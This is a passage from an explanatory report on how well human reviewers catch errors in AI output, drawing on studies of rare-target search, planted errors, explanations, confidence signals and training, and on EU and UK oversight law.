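Overrides can also be unfair. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Kentucky introduced a risk assessment partly to reform bail, but judges overrode its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew as a result.

In all of these cases except the heart treatment, people were predicting what somebody would do. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such forecasts from diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the truth. A judge can't know in advance whether a defendant will return to court, so an override replaces the model's forecast with the judge's own, and statistical models tend to be better at forecasting. The housing officer can look up what the tenant owes, so results about bail judges are a poor reason to tell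 the officer to accept the sum in a letter.

Discretion is also valuable when the machine's target leaves out something that matters. Allegheny County's score estimated the risk to a child, but staff also had to consider recent investigations and what the caller had told them, so they could trust the score completely and still have a good reason not to follow it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* adds that people may regard an individual human decision as more legitimate, which error rates don't measure.

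An organisation can give reviewers partial discretion. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit the number of exceptions a manager makes. A cap is crude, because facts that justify an override, like the broken leg, don't turn up at a steady rate. It may be better to ask reviewers to name the fact behind each override and say how they know it. An analyst who can write "the supplier's billing office denies the change" should be free to override at once, but one who can only write "this feels wrong" should usually call that office first.

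## How rarity, time pressure and workload affect reviewers

As an AI system becomes more accurate, its reviewers see fewer errors, and people often miss things that rarely occur. Even a well-qualified reviewer may let an error through because correcting it takes effort, time is short or there is too much to review.

### When errors are rare

Psychologists study rarity with visual search tasks, in which people decide whether each image in a series contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. In a simulated baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Some real targets are even rarer, such as breast cancer, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts at three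 or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds that can shift: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence. They also look at fewer objects, according to eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019). Their ability to tell targets from harmless items changes much less. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

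It is partly reasonable for reviewers to demand more evidence before flagging a case when bad cases are rare. Under the rule for overriding a machine, if the share of bad cases falls from 50% to 1%, the evidence needed to justify a flag becomes 99 times as strong. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 cases, ten of them bad, and misjudges 7% of both the bad and the harmless ones, making about 0.7 misses and 69 false alarms. If the reviewer becomes stricter and misses 30% of the bad cases, the standard model of detection predicts false alarms on only about 0.8% of the harmless ones, for a total of three misses and eight false alarms.

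Total errors fall from 70 to 11, but misses quadruple. The change is an improvement only if a miss does less than about 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the earlier example, where a miss lets through a fraudulent payment of £20,000 and a false alarm costs a £10 phone call, a miss does 2,000 times as much harm.

Feedback can worsen the effect of rarity on reviewers. Caruso and colleagues report a comparison of two similar studies in which rarity had a larger effect when people were told after each image whether they had been right. A long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers probably taught them to expect nothing. The students in Jones and colleagues' study needed feedback to learn that a chatbot was unreliable, but feedback on a very reliable tool may teach reviewers to stop checking its output.

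*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. If that is the main cause of missed errors, telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't help much, because they will still miss errors while their attention is elsewhere.

Most of this research concerns images, so the effect may be a different size for emails or drafts. The evidence on rare phishing attacks is mixed, and in the intrusion-alert experiment, sensitivity did not clearly fall when false alarms were more common.

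### Planting known errors

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also work when they are scattered through the task. Students searched 250 arrays of letters for a T among Ls, and 10% of the arrays contained one. Some students also saw 50 extra arrays, scattered among the others, that always contained a T. After each of these, the program circled the T. Students found more of the real Ts with the extra arrays than without them, and false alarms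 remained rare.

In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and how much the planted targets helped them find each letter depended on how often those targets matched it. If the same is true of drafts, planting wrong sums in a housing office's letters may help officers notice wrong sums without helping them notice when a letter fails to mention the right of appeal.

The students also saw many planted targets, which raised the share of arrays containing a T from 10% to 25%. If an AI system makes one error in 1,000 outputs, raising the share of errors to 25% would take about 330 planted errors for every 1,000 genuine outputs. Fewer might help, but Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, so a few may have little effect.

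Airports already use planted targets. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and shows that the item was fictitious as soon as the screener finds it. Agencies use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

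Telling screeners that a threat was planted partly answers Bainbridge's objection that artificial failures destroy trust in a system, because the screeners don't mistake it for a real one. An office that plants errors in letters to tenants must also catch any its reviewers miss before the letters are sent.

Planted errors need to be realistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that screeners recognise some of the projected images as artificial, and that others show a threat where no terrorist would put it because it is too easy to find. Screeners who learn to spot such images could score well without getting better at finding real weapons. An organisation that reviews AI output can reduce this problem by planting mistakes its own system has made.

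The experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. They might still help where only one person screens each image. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports a consultant's advice that banks periodically insert errors into AI output and share the results with reviewers anonymously, but it cites no trial of this practice. So there is little evidence so far that a practical number of planted errors would keep reviewers alert.

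Researchers have also tried to change people's expectations by falsely telling them they had missed targets. This can make people search less conservatively, but an employer who did it would be deceiving its staff about their own performance.

### When a correction takes effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually written by the researchers, and participants had to say whether it was correct. When they judged a figure wrong, half of the participants only had to mark it, while the other half also had to type the right one.

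In the 2025 preprint, people who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones than those who did not have to. They also made fewer false objections. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. Having to find the right figure may have discouraged some people from objecting and shown others that the AI was right.

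Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct whatever the first group flags. They didn't test this arrangement. It would spare the first group the extra work that comes with objecting, but it might also remove a useful check on false objections.

Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers did not try to change attitudes, but measured them in a survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the participants had completed. The sceptics also made more false objections. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%.

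Sceptical reviewers might lose their advantage with a more accurate tool. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, suspicion would raise accuracy only if it increased the share of errors caught by more than 19 percentage points for each point it added to the share of correct outputs that reviewers objected to.

Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference. Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of their £1.95. The bonus was worth an average of only 7.5 pence per person, so this was a weak test of whether pay can improve reviewing. However, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewards reduced the effect of rarity in a visual search task.

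Money also can't make up for missing knowledge. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules on which emissions to count.

### When time is short

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with predictions from a working AI system. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

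| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct first judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it put the image on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%. The 7% figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the participant's first judgement was wrong.

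The AI reduced the average error, but when participants followed it across the 25% line, they ended up on the wrong side more often (38 times) than the right side (29 times). A hospital that looked only at average error would miss this. Some of these changes may have been unrelated to the AI, since experts can give different estimates when they see the same image again. The AI round always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

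Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but the resulting errors were larger. This difference in size could be due to chance, because there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The evidence is stronger that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

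These results suggest that giving reviewers more time isn't a sufficient remedy, since people abandoned just as many correct judgements after wrong advice without a countdown as with one. In the visual search experiments, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect of rarity either. Extra time is probably most useful when reviewers spend it checking evidence. A countdown may imitate clinical work poorly, because the pressure there usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

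### When there is too much to review

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to code review when a software company greatly increased its output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

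By April 2026, each developer at the company was producing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
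| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number that received a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests than before but couldn't keep up with the volume.

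Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. Flat revert rates are evidence against a sudden rise in faults serious enough to be noticed and undone, but they don't show that reviewers were still catching as many errors. If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of them, 5% of changes get through with a fault. The result is the same if 6.25% are faulty and reviewers catch only a fifth. Better AI models or automated review could therefore hide a decline in human review.

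Revert rates also miss faults that nobody has noticed, faults that developers repair with a new change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults to revert. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while total pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. The company could measure the catch rate directly by planting known faults in a few pull requests and, before release, removing any that reviewers missed.

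Review comments have also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that the number of human review comments per thousand lines of code fell, even on changes with no detectable use of AI. About 80% of those changes still received a human review, so a manager who tracked only the share reviewed would have seen no decline. Reduced attention is a plausible explanation, but reviewers may also have had less to say if automated tools had already caught the simpler mistakes.

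He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track code that nobody reads. They didn't test these measures, but the need to plan for review follows from arithmetic. If a housing officer has two hours a day to review letters and a proper check takes six minutes, the officer can check 20. If the AI drafts 60, the office must find more reviewers, send fewer letters or choose which 20 get a proper check. If the officer had to review all 60, each would get only two minutes.

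## Training and screen designs that help reviewers catch errors

A housing officer with two minutes for each letter is more likely to catch a wrong sum if the screen shows the rent ledger beside the draft, because the check then takes seconds. Organisations can also mark the outputs most likely to be wrong, teach reviewers which mistakes a tool tends to make, or require reviewers to form their own view before they see an output.

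Any of these measures can also make reviewers reject more correct outputs. When one output in ten is wrong, a measure reduces the total number of errors only if it raises the share of wrong outputs caught by more than nine percentage points for every point it adds to the share of correct outputs rejected. Most trials include a higher proportion of wrong outputs than a good tool produces, which makes measures that simply increase suspicion look more effective than they would be in practice.

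### Explanations that make checking easier

Explaining an AI's answer might help people catch its errors, because a bad reason could reveal a bad answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law school questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For the law school questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

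On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which beat the AI's own 84%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference to overall accuracy, either on this task, where people scored 88%, or on the other two. Explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so they tended to be more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and law school questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

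Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. On their account, people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit. If an output has a probability *q* of being wrong, and the reviewer loses *L* by accepting a wrong one, a check that always finds the error has an expected benefit of *qL*. An explanation changes what the reviewer does only if it brings the effort of checking below that benefit.

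In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path as a coloured line, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, where following a line is much easier than solving the maze, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall.

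Other participants received the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They did no better than participants given only the suggestion. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.

People also checked the AI more, and over-relied on it less, when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. If a quarter of the AI's suggestions are wrong, checking one raises expected earnings by up to 12.5 cents with the larger bonus, but by at most a quarter of a cent with the smaller one. This may be why the much smaller bonus in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment made no difference.

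The maze experiments gave explanations an advantage because every wrong answer contained a visible fault. A language model can support an invented court ruling with a paragraph that has no visible fault. Also, software that can colour the illegal part of a path has already detected the error, so it could have withheld the suggestion.

At the housing office, the nearest equivalent of the coloured line is the evidence, such as the ledger entry beside the sum or the relevant passage of a ruling beside the claim it supports. A paragraph explaining why the tenant owes two months' rent would give the officer more to read, and the officer would still have to open the ledger.

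### Explanations of security warnings

Phishing warnings can sometimes include a fact the reader can check at a glance. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes software that works out who an email claims to be from and looks up that organisation's official email domains. It raises an alarm if the sender's domain isn't among them and the email asks the reader to do something. It explains the alarm by naming the claimed sender and the address that doesn't match.

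Twenty volunteers with computing backgrounds judged ten emails, half of them phishing. The ten who saw the software's explanations were significantly more accurate than the ten who saw only the emails, and took about 13.5 seconds less per email. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. But nobody received a warning without an explanation, so the improvement may have come partly from the software's classification. The emails also covered a narrow range, since all the phishing ones were invitations from conferences or journals and all the genuine ones were account-security notices.

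A true explanation can still support the wrong conclusion. In another test, the software flagged a genuine newsletter from the American tax authority because the authority had sent it through an outside mailing service. Liu and colleagues designed the software to catch impostors who write from their own domains. If a criminal wrote to the accounts clerk from Martin's real mailbox, the software would not flag the message, because the domain would match.

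*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for SOC analysts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
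| What would change the AI's verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with further reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The last two styles didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but both were more accurate than the first two. An explanation of what would change the verdict can help an analyst see which fact to check. For the impossible-travel alert, the explanation might be that the alert would have had low priority if the Moscow logins had come from a company VPN server. The analyst could then look for that server in the company's list. Written reasons were quickest to read, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

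Every participant had an explanation, so we can't tell from the results whether any style is better than none. The results also combine alerts the AI got right with alerts it got wrong. Rajhans reports that "trust calibration" was best with the combined display, but the questionnaire measured how much people trusted the AI, not whether they trusted it at the right times.

### Pauses and judging first

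A screen can also delay the machine's answer so that the reviewer has to think about the case first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or record their own answer first. The table combines these three delayed versions.

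| | No AI | AI's answer at once | AI's answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | (no suggestion) | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the AI's answer recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, the averages imply that participants chose correctly on about 72% of those meals when they saw its answer at once and 67% when they had to wait or act first. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that this experiment reduced reliance on correct predictions.

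If a delay raises reviewers' accuracy by 19 points on wrong suggestions and lowers it by five on right ones, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, the delay would add 2.6 errors per 100 cases. The five-point loss is approximate because it comes from rounded averages, and it could be partly due to chance. A delay may still be worthwhile with an AI that is usually right if missing an error does much more harm than objecting to a correct suggestion.

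The three delayed versions didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. Participants found the delayed versions more complex than the immediate ones. Participants who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that chooses the screen its staff like most may end up with the one that least protects them from the AI's errors.

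Later studies had mixed results on how much it protects people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Doing so seemed to help participants who rated teaching videos in the study by Dong and colleagues, but in the studies by Jones and colleagues and by Rosbach and colleagues, wrong advice still led participants to change correct first answers.

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the machine's must do the whole task, so the machine saves them little time. But the organisation gets a list of cases where the two answers differ, and it could send those to a second person instead of leaving the first reviewer to decide whether to change their answer.

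### Confidence signals

A confidence signal estimates how likely each output is to be right, so that reviewers can spend their time on the doubtful ones. In the review tasks in Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on eight of every set of 50 reviews, and seven of those eight were among the 25 on which it was less confident. A reviewer who checked only those 25 could have found seven of the errors with half the work, but would probably have missed the eighth because the AI was confident in its wrong answer.

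The signal has to be calibrated, meaning that outputs with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The AI's original confidence figures weren't calibrated, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them using other reviews with known answers. They also tried showing people reasons for both possible answers when confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain was no better than giving them the explanation alone.

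The best recent evidence for confidence signals is a trial that Qazi's team posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the six. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation.

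Three language models supplied the percentage by rating their confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registered plan named Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and gave these rules for the light:

- Red meant that the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

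If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, an average rating of 85% would turn the light red and 95% would turn it orange.

Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is a worthwhile improvement in people who were already trained, but it averages the cases with sound advice and those with errors. If the signals made no difference on the sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points.

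The same average could also hide a loss on sound advice. Half of the recommendations in this trial were wrong, so a gain of 20 points on flawed advice and a drop of five on sound advice would raise the average by 7.5 points. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten was wrong, the same changes would lower the average by 2.5 points. The plan included comparing the effect across the colours, which could help distinguish these possibilities.

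The trial also can't separate the effects of the light and the general accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both. The light probably had the larger effect, since a general figure doesn't show which of the six recommendations to doubt.

The light is in effect a second opinion from three other readings of the case, and its value depends on whether those readings catch the first model's errors. Catching them may have been easier in the trial than it is in practice, because the researchers had inserted the errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may well repeat it when rating the answer, and the other two models may too. A reassuring colour would then give the physician a reason to check less.

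### Teaching reviewers where a tool fails

A reviewer who knows a tool's weak spots can recognise doubtful cases without a signal on the screen. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to find those weak spots automatically and teach them before people start using the tool. They tested it by asking people whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light. The AI was right on 78% of pictures and people on 72%. The method has five steps:

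1. Collect cases with known answers. Record what people answer alone, and how often they use the AI's answer when they have it but no training.
2. Convert each case into a list of numbers, so that a computer can treat similar cases as close together.
3. Search for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer mistakes if they changed their habits, either by relying on the AI or by ignoring it. Each group must be large enough to matter, and nearly all its cases should call for the same choice.
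4. Ask a language model to describe each group. Then find a case outside the group that fits the description and one inside that doesn't, and ask for a better description. Repeat this several times.
5. Teach each group as a short lesson. The learner judges an example with the AI's answer on screen and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule for that group and look at more examples.

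The third step measures how much people would gain from each rule. Suppose people using the AI as they please misjudge 35 of a group of 100 night-time pictures. If the AI misjudges only 20, the rule "use the AI's answer on these" would prevent 15 mistakes. In the fourth step, the language model first described one group as motorways at night in any weather. The computer then found a picture outside the group that resembled this description, a busy city street at night, and the language model used it to narrow the description to roads without much traffic.

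After the lessons, people working with the AI were 5.2% more accurate at spotting traffic lights than people who had no lessons. But the lessons had no effect in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, now an old model. Displaying the rules during that task without teaching them first made people less accurate. Because the approach didn't work for both tasks, an organisation should test its lessons before relying on them.

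Learners seem to need the rule as well as the examples. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people practised on selected cases and had to work out for themselves where the AI failed. Only about half did so correctly, and those people improved. This result led the team to put the rules into words.

The description must also use something the reviewer can see before knowing the answer. Before the lessons, learners saw a card showing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of pictures, including 62% on pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% on pictures with none. A person who knew how many traffic lights a picture contained wouldn't need the AI. The card also showed 75% accuracy on pictures with daytime or overcast weather, which people can see, but that figure is too close to the average of 78% to be much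 use.

A housing office could do a simpler version by hand. Suppose it checks 500 drafted letters and finds 15 with wrong sums, 10 of which are among the 50 letters to tenants with repayment plans. The tool then gets 20% of those letters wrong and only about 1% of the rest. If officers learn to open the ledger whenever a tenant has a repayment plan, they can catch two thirds of the wrong sums by checking a tenth of the letters. They still need to check some of the others, and the office would have to repeat the exercise after a change to the tool, because the errors may then occur in different kinds of letters.

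### General training and practice with feedback

General AI training teaches people what kinds of mistakes models make and how to question their answers, but it evidently doesn't prevent over-reliance. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT at all, so the averages probably understate how much the errors hurt the performance of those who read the advice.

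In the later trial, every physician had received at least ten hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating a model's output, and screen signals still raised their scores. The training may have prevented many mistakes and left others, but neither trial had an untrained group for comparison. To find out, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of a group of untrained physicians, then test all of them with the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

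Medical schools are starting to teach these skills earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a chatbot. It notes that automation bias has rarely been evaluated at this stage of training. Among adults outside medicine, Kahn and colleagues found that a stronger background in AI didn't predict who would resist wrong advice.

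Practice with feedback, unlike a lecture, can let reviewers experience accepting a wrong output and then learning that it was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' study, students became much more resistant to an unreliable chatbot only when they learned the correct answers. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study also learned the correct answer after each case. In the book review task, but not the other two, explanations of the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less in that task because its mistakes were so obvious.

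Planted errors let reviewers practise this way even when real errors are rare or take months to discover. None of these studies compared practice on planted errors with a lecture covering the same information, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons come closest, but they combined feedback with written rules and used the AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones.

For the housing office, a practice session could contain 20 letters, four of them with mistakes the tool has actually made. After each letter, the officer would learn which sentence, if any, was wrong and which record would have shown the error. The 16 correct letters matter as much as the other four, because an officer who practises only on letters with errors might get into the habit of objecting and keep doing so at work, where most letters are right.

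### How the measures compare

| Measure | When the output is wrong | When the output is right | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that argues for the answer | More people accepted it in two of three tasks (Bansal and colleagues) | More people tended to accept it | More to read, with no overall gain |
| Explanation that exposes errors | Fewer people accepted it in large mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | No separate figure, but overall accuracy rose | Works only if errors leave a visible fault |
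| Delayed answer or judging first | Correct choices rose from 8% to 27% (*To Trust or to Think*) | Correct choices fell by roughly five points, from 72% to 67% | Slower, and people find it more complex |
| Accuracy figure with a coloured light | Scores rose by 7.6 points across right and wrong advice together (Qazi and colleagues) | No separate figure, so more false objections are possible | A wrong green light may discourage checking |
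| Lessons on a tool's weak spots | Overall accuracy rose by 5.2% in one task and not at all in another (Mozannar and colleagues) | No separate figure | Needs cases with known answers and may need repeating after updates |
| General AI training | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice | Effect unknown without an untrained group | Ten to 20 hours per person in the two physician trials |
| Practice on planted errors with feedback | Feedback helped people resist a bad chatbot, but no direct test of planted errors | May increase false objections if most practice cases are wrong | Staff time, and somebody must prepare the cases |

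## Who is qualified to review, and how the skill is kept

A clear screen and training on a tool's weaknesses help only an officer who can use them, so the housing office still has to decide who is qualified to review its letters. European law sets some requirements for that choice, but it doesn't set a standard for how well reviewers must perform.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Three of its articles matter most for reviewers.

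| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

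The December 2027 date applies to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who receives public benefits. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A phishing filter or a tool that only drafts rent letters would probably not count as high-risk, so only Article 4 would apply.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

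Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit this article for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. That power doesn't cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to choose competent reviewers.

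Article 4 of the AI Act has become weaker. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new versions. Organisations once had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must support its development, but don't have to guarantee anybody a particular level. The legislators said a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. The change may matter little for the quality of review, since general AI training evidently doesn't prevent over-reliance.

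### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can't avoid this rule by having someone approve every output unread. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

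The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. An employer may often still make such a decision, but must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

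The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the new rules in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published as a draft in March. According to legal commentary from Chambers, a person must take an active and genuine part, be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority to change the outcome. Many employers seem not to meet these requirements. The ICO discussed automated recruitment tools with over 30 employers and found that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

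Reviewers can engage seriously with an AI's output and still miss many of its errors. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts took their time and were free to disagree with the agent, but they confirmed about half of the false positives planted in its output.

### Green's objection

Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them. Such policies can then do harm, because a government can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame that official when the tool fails.

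One reply is that the law can require proof of the ability instead of assuming it. Green himself proposes something similar, in which an agency would have to show evidence that its planned oversight works and then submit its case to public review before adopting an algorithm. Articles 14 and 26 don't go that far, since they set no test or minimum catch rate, but a regulator could reasonably ask an employer how it knows its reviewers are competent.

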